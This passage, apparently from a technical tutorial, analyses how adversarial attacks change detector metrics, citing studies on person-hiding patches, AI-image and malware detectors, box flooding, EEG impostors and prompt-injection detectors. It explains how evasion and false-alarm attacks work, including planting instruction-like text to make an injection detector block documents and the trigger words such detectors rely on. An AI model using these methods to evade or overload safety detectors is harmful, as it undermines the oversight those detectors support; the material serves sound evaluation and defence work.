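| Patch | Recall |
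|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

The 100% in the first row holds by construction, because Thys and colleagues treated YOLOv2's boxes on the unaltered photographs as the ground truth. (Adhikari and colleagues used the same shortcut in their aircraft study.) Recall in this experiment is therefore the share of the original detections that remain when the patch is added, and people YOLOv2 missed from the start do not count. If YOLOv2 had originally found 90% of the people, for example, the best patch would have left it with a true recall of about 24%.

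The unoptimised random-noise patch lowered recall by 13 points, and the best adversarial patch lowered it by another 61. Patches optimised to lower the class score worked much less well and tended to make YOLOv2 report a different kind of object where the person stood. One of the patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one.

All five recall figures come from patches that Thys and colleagues added digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but they did not count detections in the film. The patches did not transfer well to detectors with a very different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

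Recall at a threshold of 0.4 is one point on the curve of recall against confidence threshold. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) plotted this curve for people wearing clothes with an adversarial texture, and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over many thresholds. At viewing angles of 0° and 180° the average was about 1.0, so the wearer escaped detection at almost every threshold above 0.1. A lower average would be harder to interpret, because an attack with an average of 0.5 could succeed half the time at every threshold, or always at high thresholds and never at low ones.

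### Separating the attack from the covering

For each of their eleven models, Liang and colleagues left out the images in which a plain grey patch was enough to hide the person. This patch was a square over the middle of the person, half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. A model located the person if its box and the true box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5. (This is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together.) Liang and colleagues then replaced the grey square with the adversarial patch and computed the conditional attack success rate:

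cASR = images lost under the adversarial patch / images kept under the grey patch

Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 images with the grey patch and on 90 with the adversarial one, including the same 40. The ordinary ASR is 90%, which includes failures that covering the person would have caused anyway. The cASR is 83%, because the adversarial patch caused failures on 50 of the 60 images that the model got right with the grey patch. Subtracting one failure rate from the other would give only 50%, because it divides those 50 failures by all 100 images. Without this control, a benchmark would also penalise models that draw tight boxes, which lose overlap when the patch hides the person's centre, while a loose box may still pass the test.

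Liang and colleagues trained each patch on 1,324 images, tested it on 331 others with exactly one person each, and varied the detectors' confidence thresholds. The cASR rose with the threshold for all six:

| Detector | At 0.1 | At the usual threshold | At the strictest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (0.5) | 83.8% (0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% (0.5) | 67.9% (0.7) |
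| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (0.3) | 23.1% (0.4) |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (0.3) | 77.4% (0.4) |

The size of the rise roughly indicates where the attacked scores ended up. For YOLO11s, the patch already suppressed two thirds of the detections at a threshold of 0.1, so raising the threshold to 0.7 made a fairly small difference. GDINO-Tiny lost almost no detections at 0.1 but four in five at 0.4. Its patch left most people with confidence scores between those two values, so the attack's success depended on the threshold.

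A model can fail in three ways in this experiment. An omission is an image with no box at all, a substitution is a box on the patch (which is also a false positive), and a displacement is a box on neither the patch nor the person. For five of the models, as shares of the images kept under the grey patch:

| Model | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
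| GDINO-Base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |

The last three are vision-language models. InternVL3-2B is one of the two models that need a particular token before any box, while Qwen3-VL-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B write coordinates as ordinary text.

The low figures for the text-writing models depend on how accurate a box has to be. When Liang and colleagues required an overlap of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cASR of Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, still with no omissions. The cASR of PaliGemma 2-3B, the other model with a token that precedes the box, rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%.

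The cASR of these models also depends on the wording of the prompt. For MiniCPM-V 4.6, it was 9.2% with the prompt Liang and colleagues used to train the patch, and 42.7% with a paraphrase. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, paraphrases lowered the cASR from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%.

On 999 street scenes from a driving dataset, which none of the patches had been trained on, the cASR of InternVL3-2B fell from 57.7% to 35.4%. Omissions fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, but displacements rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. The model failed less often, but in most of its failures it now passed an ordinary-looking box to the next system. All of these results are for digital patches and assume an attacker with full access to the model.

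### A small fall in AUC and a large fall in recall

A detector can lose much of its recall while its AUROC (often shortened to AUC) stays high. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth tested this in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), using real photographs and Stable Diffusion images they generated from ten prompts. Their main detector was a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions.

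The attacker could change only a horizontal band across the top or bottom of each generated image, 22% of its height, as if adding the caption strip of a meme. Within the band, no pixel could change by more than 16/255. Budhkar and colleagues ran PGD through simulated resizing, compression and screenshots, so that the perturbation would survive an upload to a social platform. With the bottom band, the results on one set of test images were:

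| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes passed as real | 1.0% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 82.0% |
| AUC | 0.997 | 0.938 |

Recall, the share of fakes that did not pass as real, fell from 99% to 64% (95% confidence interval 58% to 71%). The AUROC fell by only 0.059 because it measures how often a fake scores higher than a real image, regardless of the threshold. A fake that drops just below the threshold becomes a miss, but it may still score higher than nearly every real image. Similarly, in the running example, a shift of 1 cuts recall from 75% to 37% but lowers the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.92.

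The AUC also changes little under large shifts in score when it is near the top of its range. If the scores in both classes were normal with equal spread, the fakes' scores would have to drop by 1.7 standard deviations for the AUC to fall from 0.997 to 0.938. That shift would cut recall from 99% to 73%, which is still above the measured 64%.

In a separate comparison, Budhkar and colleagues tested a harsher attack that optimised a new perturbation for each image. The AUC fell to 0.705 and the classifier labelled 78% of the fakes as real, but accuracy was 88.5%, higher than under the milder attack in the table. With 78% of the fakes missed, accuracy could be that high only if fakes made up no more than about 15% of the images, so the two accuracy figures are not comparable. When all images shared a single perturbation, the classifier labelled 34.5% of the fakes as real and the AUC was 0.923.

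Average precision, the usual summary for object detectors, can stay the same even when recall at a fixed threshold falls. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) set a threshold that kept precision above 99% and counted an attack as successful if it pushed the scores of real faces below that threshold. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so such an attack would not change it if every face still outranked the false detections, even if no face remained above the threshold.

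Budhkar and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely a detector's confidence matches its accuracy. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. ECE rose from 0.167 on clean images to 0.251 with the bottom-band attack and 0.237 with the top-band attack.

The detector was already poorly calibrated on clean inputs, with an ECE of 0.167, before the attack caused what they call a calibration collapse. Since it was right at least 97% of the time on those inputs, it must usually have been underconfident. Under attack, their plots of confidence against accuracy showed high confidence in wrong answers instead. This change is more worrying than the rise of about 0.08 in ECE, because a moderator who trusts confident verdicts would let those fakes through.

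The ECE also depends on the mix of inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on detectors of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model reads), illustrated this with synthetic scores. With the scores and threshold fixed, a calibration error pooled over both classes changed with the share of harmless inputs, while measures computed only on attacks stayed flat. One of these is the attack-class Brier score, the average squared distance between the detector's probability and 1 over all true attacks. A missed attack with a probability of 0.4 has a squared distance of 0.36, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a squared distance of 0.90. Both misses lower recall equally at a threshold of 0.5, but the second is much further from being detected.

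### Why some models keep their recall

High accuracy on unaltered inputs is a poor guide to recall under attack. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images at ε = 16/255. PGD with full access to each detector reduced the AUROC to 0.00 for five of them, including two that had scored 0.99 on clean images, and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. They then attacked each detector with perturbations built on the other six. Of the two detectors with the lowest clean AUROCs, the one at 0.84 was the most resistant of the seven, losing 54.7% of its AUROC, and the one at 0.73 was the least resistant, losing 97.6%. They perturbed real images as well as generated ones and used no threshold, so these figures measure how much the attacks degraded the detectors' ranking of generated images above real ones and cannot be converted into recall.

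How much the attacker's permitted changes can move the score is a better guide to the loss of recall. Li and colleagues tested their malware detector against MalGuise, an attack that sees only the detector's score. It reroutes a program's function calls and inserts filler instructions while keeping the program working. On average, MalGuise evaded the undefended detector with 13% of the malware it had previously caught, compared with over 90% for MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their detector's image network, which responds to overall structure and is largely unaffected by small local changes. PGD, which can change every pixel, reduced the same detector's recall to zero.

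The choice of features can have a similar effect. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compared a widely used feature set, EMBER, with hand-selected features. It ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. After the attacks, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a program by its most similar training examples, detected none of the samples with EMBER and 93.5% with the selected features. Most of the EMBER models had an AUROC above 0.90, so an ordinary test would not have revealed their weakness.

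In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the models that lost the most people were those where a single quantity, such as a confidence score or an opening token, controlled whether a box appeared. YOLO-World was an exception, losing only 18.2% even though it uses a confidence threshold. Thys and colleagues had also found that lowering the score for whether a box contains any object worked far better than lowering the score for "person".

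Adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) protects recall mainly against the attack used in training. When Li and colleagues trained on perturbations of 2/255 and attacked at 8/255, the attack success rate against their best version was 70% at a false positive rate of 2%. Training at 8/255 reduced this to 9%. None of the versions trained on PGD reliably resisted MalGuise, and PGD made the versions trained on MalGuise miss every positive they had caught before the attack.

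A low ASR can also conceal a low starting point. Averaged over the three false positive rates, Li and colleagues report these figures for MalGuise, to which the last column adds a rough estimate of clean recall × (1 − ASR):

| Training | Clean recall | ASR | Estimated recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% | 12.9% | 61% |
| MalGuise on recent malware only | 70.0% | 5.1% | 66% |
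| MalGuise on older and recent malware | 31.3% | 3.2% | 30% |

The third version has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and by far the worst recall. The estimates are probably too high, because the ASR was measured on malware that all nine models caught, which tends to have large margins.

Adversarial training can reduce recall on ordinary inputs by much less. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of malicious Python packages on packages whose code they had disguised without changing what it did. They report that this made the detector 2.5 times as robust. On 122,398 packages collected over 80 days, it found six more disguised malicious packages than the original detector, a gain of 10%, and missed two undisguised ones that the original had caught.

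An attacker can respond to adversarial training by building a new perturbation against the retrained model. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between optimising patches against YOLOv10 and retraining the detector on them. Later versions of the detector performed better than earlier ones, but each recovered only part of its performance against patches from the next round.

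Smoothing, which combines a classifier's decisions on many randomly altered copies of an input, has produced some of the smallest reported drops in recall. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) tested it on malware that an automatic tool had rewritten, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the features. At the highest noise level, recall was 86.97% for the ordinary classifier and 99.62% for the smoothed one. But random noise is a much weaker test than a search guided by the classifier's score, and it is the kind of perturbation smoothing handles best.

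## How precision changes when positives or negatives are perturbed

An evasion attack lowers precision as well as recall, although it creates no false alarms. As positives in the running example drop below the threshold of 2.33, the same nine false positives make up a larger share of the flags that remain:

| Shift in positives' scores | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
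| 0 | 75 | 9 | 75% | 89% |
| −1 | 37 | 9 | 37% | 80% |
| −2 | 9 | 9 | 9% | 50% |
| −3 | 1 | 9 | 1% | 10% |

At a shift of −3, positives and negatives have the same distribution of scores. The classifier then flags inputs no better than random selection from the 1,000 would, so precision equals the prevalence of 10%.

A shift of −1 halves recall but lowers precision by only nine points. Precision depends on the ratio of true positives to false positives, which is 75 to 9, or 8.3 to 1, before the shift. Halving recall halves this ratio to 4.1 to 1, so four flags in five are still correct.

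### High precision with very low recall

Precision can stay almost unchanged under an evasion attack if the FPR is close to zero. Suppose a second detector has the same recall as the first but an FPR of 0.01%. The same shifts of −1 and −2 lower its precision from 99.9% to 99.8% and then 99.0%, while its recall falls from 75% to 9%. With an FPR of zero, precision would stay at 100% until the detector missed every positive, and would then be undefined because the detector flagged nothing.

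An operator whose staff check only flagged inputs can measure precision but does not see the positives that were missed. For the second detector, the only visible sign of the attack would be a drop in the number of flags, which could also happen because fewer positives had arrived.

Precision can rise during an evasion attack if the attacker sends many more positives. If 1,000 positives arrive instead of 100 and the attacker lowers each score by 2, the original detector flags 92 of them along with the usual nine negatives. Its precision is 91%, slightly higher than before the attack, but it misses 908 positives.

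### Perturbed negatives

A false-positive attack leaves recall at 75% and adds false alarms. If an attacker raises all 900 negatives' scores by the same amount, the results are:

| Shift in negatives' scores | True positives | False positives | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 9 | 1% | 89% |
| +0.5 | 75 | 30 | 3% | 71% |
| +1 | 75 | 83 | 9% | 47% |
| +2 | 75 | 334 | 37% | 18% |

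Raising the negatives' scores by 1 reduces precision by 42 points, while lowering the positives' scores by 1 reduces it by nine. The threshold is far out in the upper tail of the negatives' scores, with few negatives above it and many just below. Raising their scores therefore multiplies the number of false positives by nine, whereas lowering the positives' scores only halves the number of true positives.

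The attacker doesn't need access to every negative. Raising the scores of 100 negatives by 3 gives them the same distribution as the positives, so the detector flags 75 of them. With the eight expected from the other 800, the total is 83 false positives, the same number that results from raising all 900 scores by 1.

If evasion lowers positives' scores by 1 and a false-positive attack raises negatives' scores by 1, the detector flags 37 positives and 83 negatives, and precision is 31%. Evasion divides the odds that a flag is correct by 2 and the false-positive attack divides them by 9, so together they divide the odds by about 18.

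### When positives are rare

An attack that shifts scores by a given amount divides these odds by the same factor at any prevalence. But the starting odds depend on prevalence, so the loss of precision does too. For a shift of 1 in each direction:

| Prevalence | No attack | Evasion | False-positive attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 89% | 80% |
| 10% | 89% | 80% | 47% | 31% |
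| 1% | 43% | 27% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the evasion attack lowers precision from 43% to 27%. On a test set that is half positives, the same attack appears to lower precision by only two points.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated how much prevalence alone affects detectors of prompt injection. They trained two neural networks, DeBERTa-v3 and the smaller DistilBERT, to separate injections from harmless prompts. They then used each detector's recall and FPR at its chosen threshold to work out its precision for three mixes of traffic. The last column adds the running example without an attack:

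| Harmless prompts to injections | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilBERT | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 89.3% | 81.3% | 89% |
| 99:1 | 43.1% | 28.4% | 43% |
| 999:1 | 7.0% | 3.8% | 7% |

Each detector's model and threshold are the same in every row. DeBERTa-v3's precision matches that of the running example because its recall is also about 75 times its FPR. It is otherwise a much better detector, catching over 98% of injections in the ordinary test set. If an evasion attack halved its recall, its precision at 999:1 would fall from 7.0% to 3.6%.

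These figures are calculated from a formula, not measured on live traffic. The calculation assumes that harmless prompts in real use receive the same scores as those in the test set, and the rest of Shire and Kim's benchmark shows how easily this assumption can fail. Their attackers also never adapt to the detector.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600 to be difficult. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones they wrote, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. If 90% of traffic were harmless and all of it resembled the public prompts, DeBERTa-v3's precision would be about 26% instead of 89%.

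The simplest detector in the benchmark, a logistic regression on words and pairs of words, shows how this can happen. It gave large positive weights to "disregard", "system", "instructions" and "hidden". Words associated with overriding instructions also appeared in 23% of the public harmless prompts. The detector assigned an injection probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. A person who wanted a harmless message blocked could add more of these words to it. Shire and Kim could not inspect the neural detectors in the same way, and they only hypothesize that those detectors rely on similar cues.

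Changing the format of a prompt can also produce false positives. Shire and Kim altered 333 of the harmless security-related prompts in three ways and measured how many DeBERTa-v3 flagged:

| Change to the prompt | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrapped in JSON, a common data format | 72% |
| Padded with surrounding text | 80% |
| Given a prefix that imitates system instructions | 92% |

For comparison, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 38% of all 1,472 unaltered prompts. The changes were meant to preserve each prompt's meaning, but nobody checked this independently, and a prefix that imitates instructions could make some prompts ambiguous. Shire and Kim did not use the detector's scores to design the changes, so an attacker who searched for the most effective wording would probably do better. Many of the false positives score far above the threshold. In one trained version of DeBERTa-v3, 32% of the unaltered security-related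 prompts scored at least 0.9, so raising the threshold slightly would remove few of these false positives.

### A patch that hides a face and resembles one

In the running example, each perturbation changes one score. An object detector scores thousands of possible boxes in every image, so a single patch can remove a correct box and add a false one. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* measured both effects in 2019. The researchers pasted a square patch over the upper part of every face in a large set of photographs, with sides about half as long as the face. They kept the detector's threshold at 0.99:

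| Patch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 22.5% |
| Random noise | 99.4% | 14.2% |
| Photograph of another face | 61.8% | 8.3% |
| Optimised to hide the real face | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| Optimised on a different detector, Faster R-CNN | 46.3% | 1.2% |
| Optimised to hide the real face and the patch | 98.7% | 5.4% |

Recall was low even without a patch because the threshold was strict and many of the faces were hard to detect. On the easiest subset, it was 73.4%.

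According to the study, recall fell because the patch pushed the scores of real faces below 0.99, and precision fell because the optimised patch came to look like a face and the detector scored the patch itself above 0.99. Patches that started as noise, a lemon or a parachute all ended up resembling faces.

The published figures support this explanation. For every 100 real faces, the detector originally found 22.5 and drew about 0.14 false boxes. With the optimised patch, it found 1.4 and drew about 18. If the number of false boxes had stayed the same, the loss of recall would have lowered precision only to about 91%.

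The optimisation allowed these false boxes because it lowered the scores only of boxes whose intersection over union with a real face was above 0.6. A box drawn tightly around the patch covers about a quarter of the face's area, so its score was not lowered. For the last patch in the table, the researchers also lowered the scores of confident boxes around the patch. This kept precision at 98.7% while recall fell to 5.4%, as happens in an evasion attack when false alarms are rare.

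The patch optimised on Faster R-CNN reduced recall about as much as the one built for the detector itself, but precision was 46.3% instead of 7.3%. It produced only about 1.4 false boxes per 100 faces, so a patch can hide faces without producing nearly as many false detections. Adding a face was also a much weaker attack. Two other photographs lowered precision to 83.6% and 98.9%, and with all three photographs the detector still found 8% to 10% of the real faces.

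### Flooding an image with boxes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, produced false positives by attacking a later step in object detection. YOLOv3, their main target, proposes 10,647 boxes for an image and reduces them to a short list as follows:

1. Discard every box whose score is below the threshold, here 0.5.
2. Keep the remaining box with the highest score.
3. Delete other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, since they probably mark the same object.
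4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes are left to check.

Steps 2 to 4 are known as non-maximum suppression. The attack uses the gradient to push the scores of all the boxes towards 1, which gets them past the threshold. It also shrinks the boxes until they barely overlap, so the detector no longer treats them as duplicates. The detector then covers the image with small boxes that score so high that raising the threshold would do little to remove them.

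Wang and colleagues report that the attack raised the "false positive rate" to 99.9%. They define this rate as false boxes divided by all boxes in the output, which is 1 minus precision, so precision fell to 0.1%. The result does not mean that the detector accepted 99.9% of the boxes it should have rejected. For example, if it returned 4,995 false boxes and 5 correct ones, their rate would be 99.9%, but the detector would have accepted only 47% of the 10,642 candidates it should have rejected.

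Even at the attack's lowest strength setting, at least 90% of the boxes were false. Mean average precision across all object classes fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%. Part of that drop may come from missed objects, because the attack also shrinks the boxes around real objects, and a box that is too small no longer counts as correct.

The highest figures are less representative because they come from the stronger settings, at which the attack distorted images much more and often failed. In a trial on ten images, Wang and colleagues found a suitable perturbation for all ten at settings up to 0.6, but for only four at 0.9.

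### Changing the true class

The Type I attack of Tang and colleagues changes an image of a 3 into a real 8 that the classifier still labels a 3. This creates a false positive without moving a score across the threshold.

In the running example, suppose a Type I attack turns 38 of the 75 true positives into real negatives that still score above the threshold. The detector still flags 84 inputs, but only 37 of them are now positives, so precision falls from 89% to 44%. An evasion attack on the same 38 inputs would lower precision only to 80%, because the detector would no longer flag them. The Type I attack also reduces the number of positives from 100 to 62, so recall is 37 out of 62, or 60%, compared with 37% under the evasion attack. If an evaluator kept the labels from before the Type I attack, both measures would appear unchanged.

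According to Tang and colleagues, evasion exploits a feature that affects the classifier's score but not the true class, while a Type I attack exploits a feature that determines the true class but that the classifier ignores.

They demonstrated the second problem with points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1.0. Their network had 90 hidden units, so it ignored ten directions. It still misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 random points, because a random point's distance from the centre is spread over all the directions and the other 90 were enough to estimate it. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ten ignored directions, which changes its true class without changing its score.

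Tests that use only random points or only evasion attacks would miss this weakness. Tang and colleagues warn that some defences against evasion could make it worse, because a classifier that responds to fewer features may ignore more of the ones that matter.

### Impostors accepted by a brainwave detector

In biometric authentication, a false positive is an impostor whom the system accepts as someone else. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) studies systems that identify people by EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from scalp electrodes. The main system summarises how the signals at different electrodes vary together and compares the result with a stored template for the claimed identity. It accepts the person if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which Tapal and Bagley set to reject a chosen share of genuine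 recordings from the enrolment data.

The attacker has an EEG recording from another person and can see only whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt. An automated search chooses among eight kinds of changes, such as adding noise, shuffling segments or mixing one electrode's signal into another's. It favours changes that lead to acceptance and, to a lesser extent, those that alter the recording only slightly.

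Tapal and Bagley ran the attack at five thresholds on recordings from people who were watching rapidly changing images or letters, or resting. The table gives the share of impostor attempts that the system accepted, with names in brackets for the source datasets. The percentages in the headings are the shares of genuine recordings that the threshold was set to reject:

| Recording | Unaltered, 10% | Attacked, 5% | Attacked, 10% | Attacked, 15% | Attacked, 20% | Attacked, 25% |
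|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (Zhang) | 10.3% | 23.7% | 13.5% | 9.8% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| Letters (Won) | 11.1% | 19.6% | 16.2% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Rest, eyes open (Wang) | 81.8% | 89.1% | 78.4% | 70.6% | 65.3% | 57.3% |
| Rest, eyes closed (Wang) | 81.2% | 88.0% | 76.0% | 66.6% | 56.9% | 51.6% |
| Rest, eyes open (COG-BCI) | 89.6% | 93.1% | 85.7% | 80.6% | 75.7% | 69.5% |
| Rest, eyes closed (COG-BCI) | 84.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% | 71.4% | 66.8% | 60.5% |

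At the 10% setting, the system already accepted 81% to 90% of unaltered resting recordings from impostors, and the attack lowered that share by three to five points. The attacked figures alone would wrongly suggest that the attack works best on these recordings. The attack could not match the unaltered acceptance rate because all eight of its options changed the signal, whereas a real attacker would replay the recording unchanged. In the image and letter datasets, the attack created false positives, raising acceptance by three and five points respectively.

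With equal numbers of genuine users and impostors, precision in the letter dataset would fall from 88% to 84% under attack at the 10% setting. For the Wang dataset's eyes-open resting recordings, precision would be about 52% before any attack, compared with 50% for a system that accepted everyone.

Tapal and Bagley also tested recordings of people imagining hand movements. At the 10% setting, the system accepted none of the attacked recordings in one dataset and 5.4% in the other, compared with 0% and 7.4% of the unaltered recordings. The search therefore did not raise the acceptance rate here either.

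A threshold can also reject more genuine attempts than intended. On recordings the system had not used for enrolment, a threshold set to reject 10% of genuine attempts rejected 24% in the image dataset and 17% in the letter dataset. A second scoring method, Gaussian naive Bayes, accepted at most 0.1% of attacked recordings in these datasets, but it also rejected 79% and 52% of genuine attempts, respectively. Its low acceptance rate may therefore come from an unusually strict threshold rather than resistance to the attack.

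### Who gains from false alarms

An impostor benefits directly from a false positive because it grants access to someone else's account or building. Other attackers benefit from how false positives affect the people who rely on the detector.

A false-positive attack can be used to overload reviewers. Suppose the operator in the running example has enough staff to check 84 flags, the number the detector normally raises. An attack that shifts every negative by 1 increases the number of flags to 158, of which 75 are still true positives. If staff check 84 of them at random, they find about 40 positives instead of 75. If they check the highest scores first, they find about 56. Reviewers therefore miss many of the positives that the detector flags, but a test that measured only recall would not reveal this, because the detector's recall stays at 75%. An attacker could time the false alarms to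 coincide with a real attack, and would need only harmless inputs to create them.

False alarms can also block legitimate activity when the detector acts without human review. Shire and Kim point out that a prompt-injection detector in front of a language model blocks flagged prompts before they reach the model. Someone who planted instruction-like text in a shared document could therefore stop an AI assistant from reading the document, even if the text contained no working attack. Wang and colleagues give automated inventory management as another example of a system that false detections could make unusable.

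An attacker may also want the operator to stop trusting the detector. At a precision of 47%, more than half of its flags are wrong, and staff who have learned to expect false alarms may dismiss real ones. If the operator switches the detector off, it misses every positive, including those the attacker could never have pushed below the threshold, and recall falls to zero.

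## What a new threshold recovers and which false positives remain

An operator can try a new threshold before switching off a detector that an attack has made unreliable. This works well when the attack has moved the scores but positives still score higher than negatives. If many positives and negatives now have the same scores, any threshold will miss positives or flag negatives.

### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

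Suppose every score in the running example falls by 1, perhaps because a platform has started compressing all the images it receives. The positives' scores now follow N(2,1) and the negatives' N(−1,1). At the old threshold of 2.33, recall falls from 75% to 37%. A new threshold of 1.33 restores both the recall of 75% and the FPR of 1%, because every score is again as far from the threshold as before. The AUROC stays at 0.98 because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

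An evasion attack with a shift of 1 also lowers recall to 37%, but it leaves the negatives at N(0,1). The distance between the two means shrinks from 3 to 2, and the AUROC falls to 0.92. The attack lowers the ROC curve, and a new threshold can only select a different point on that lower curve.

A new threshold can recover most of the recall lost to a large score shift, at a low FPR, if the classes were far apart before the attack. Suppose a detector's scores follow N(10,1) for positives and N(0,1) for negatives, and its threshold is 6. An attack that lowers the positives' scores by 6 reduces recall from almost 100% to 2%. With a threshold of 2.33, the detector would catch 95% of the same attacked positives at an FPR of 1%.

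An attack can also lower accuracy while improving the ranking. *AdAUC* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a diagram in which accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 but the AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762. These values match a set of three positives and seven negatives, which form 21 positive-negative pairs. The attack leaves two more inputs on the wrong side of the threshold, but the number of correctly ordered pairs rises from 15 to 16.

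### Retuning the running example

To regain a recall of 75% after an evasion shift of 1, the operator has to lower the threshold to 1.33, which is 0.67 below the positives' new mean. The FPR is then 1 − Φ(1.33) = 9.2%. The number of false positives rises from 9 to 83, and precision falls from 89% to 47%. Larger shifts make the same recall more expensive:

| Shift in positives' scores | Threshold for 75% recall | FPR | False positives | Precision | AUROC |
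|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 9 | 89% | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 1.83 | 3% | 30 | 71% | 0.96 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 9% | 83 | 47% | 0.92 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 37% | 334 | 18% | 0.76 |
| −3 | −0.67 | 75% | 674 | 10% | 0.50 |

An operator who must keep the FPR at 1% cannot recover any recall by choosing a new threshold. The attack did not change the negatives, so the threshold that meets the limit is still 2.33, and recall is still 37%.

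To find out how much of the damage a new threshold can repair, an evaluator can take labelled inputs from the attack, choose the threshold that gives the best result on them, and measure the error that remains. This requires a single measure to optimise. One common choice is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

In the running example, F1 is 81% before the attack and 51% after a shift of 1. The best threshold for the attacked scores is about 1.7, where the detector catches 62 positives, raises 40 false alarms and has an F1 of 61%. The new threshold therefore recovers 10 of the 30 points lost to the attack. The other 20 are lost because the scores of positives and negatives overlap, so recovering them would require a different model.

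The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of attacked inputs and measure the result on another, since a threshold looks better on the set it was fitted to than it would elsewhere. The result still overstates what an operator could achieve during an attack, when labels may arrive late or not at all.

### A repair in a detector of network attacks

In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of attacks that overload a mobile phone network. The detector covers a grid of 81 cells in Milan. For every ten-minute period, it uses the volume of texts, calls and internet traffic to estimate the probability that each cell is under attack.

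Real examples of attacks that flood a cell with text messages are scarce, so the researchers had to simulate them. In earlier simulations, an attack multiplied a cell's text messages by 169.5, which the detector could easily spot. Hussain and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on normal traffic and multiplied its text-message volumes by two to five. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's F1 score for these attacks fell from 100% to zero.

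They then retrained the detector on harder synthetic attacks. For the version built on ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was still below 10%. The researchers chose a new threshold on half of 168 grids containing simulated attacks and tested it on the other half. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised F1 from 4.82% to 99.55%, with an AUC of 1.0 and an FPR of 0%. With no false positives, those F1 scores correspond to a recall of about 2.5% before retuning and 99% after it. Nearly all the attacked cells scored below 0.5 but still above the unattacked ones.

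This is about as much as a new threshold can recover, but the attacks were synthetic samples rather than perturbed versions of existing inputs, so the result does not show how well retuning works against an attacker with a perturbation budget. The test was also easier than real use because every grid in both halves was under attack, and the attacks always affected the same 40 cells. A detector that had learned only which cells were affected could have reached an F1 of 100% without using the traffic data.

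### Overlap in detectors of prompt injection

*Confidently Wrong* reports a case where retuning fails. It set each detector's threshold for a 1% FPR on standalone prompts, then tested the detector on indirect injections, which are hidden inside a document. Of these injections, 60 inserted scams or misinformation and 150 were meant to hijack the model's output, for example by making the model reply in emoji. The test also included 778 harmless documents.

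The last column of this table gives the share of attacks missed after a new threshold had restored an FPR of 1% on the harmless documents:

| Detector | Injection | AUC | FPR, old threshold | Missed, old threshold | Missed, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Scams and misinformation | 0.444 | 39.7% | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Hijacking | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
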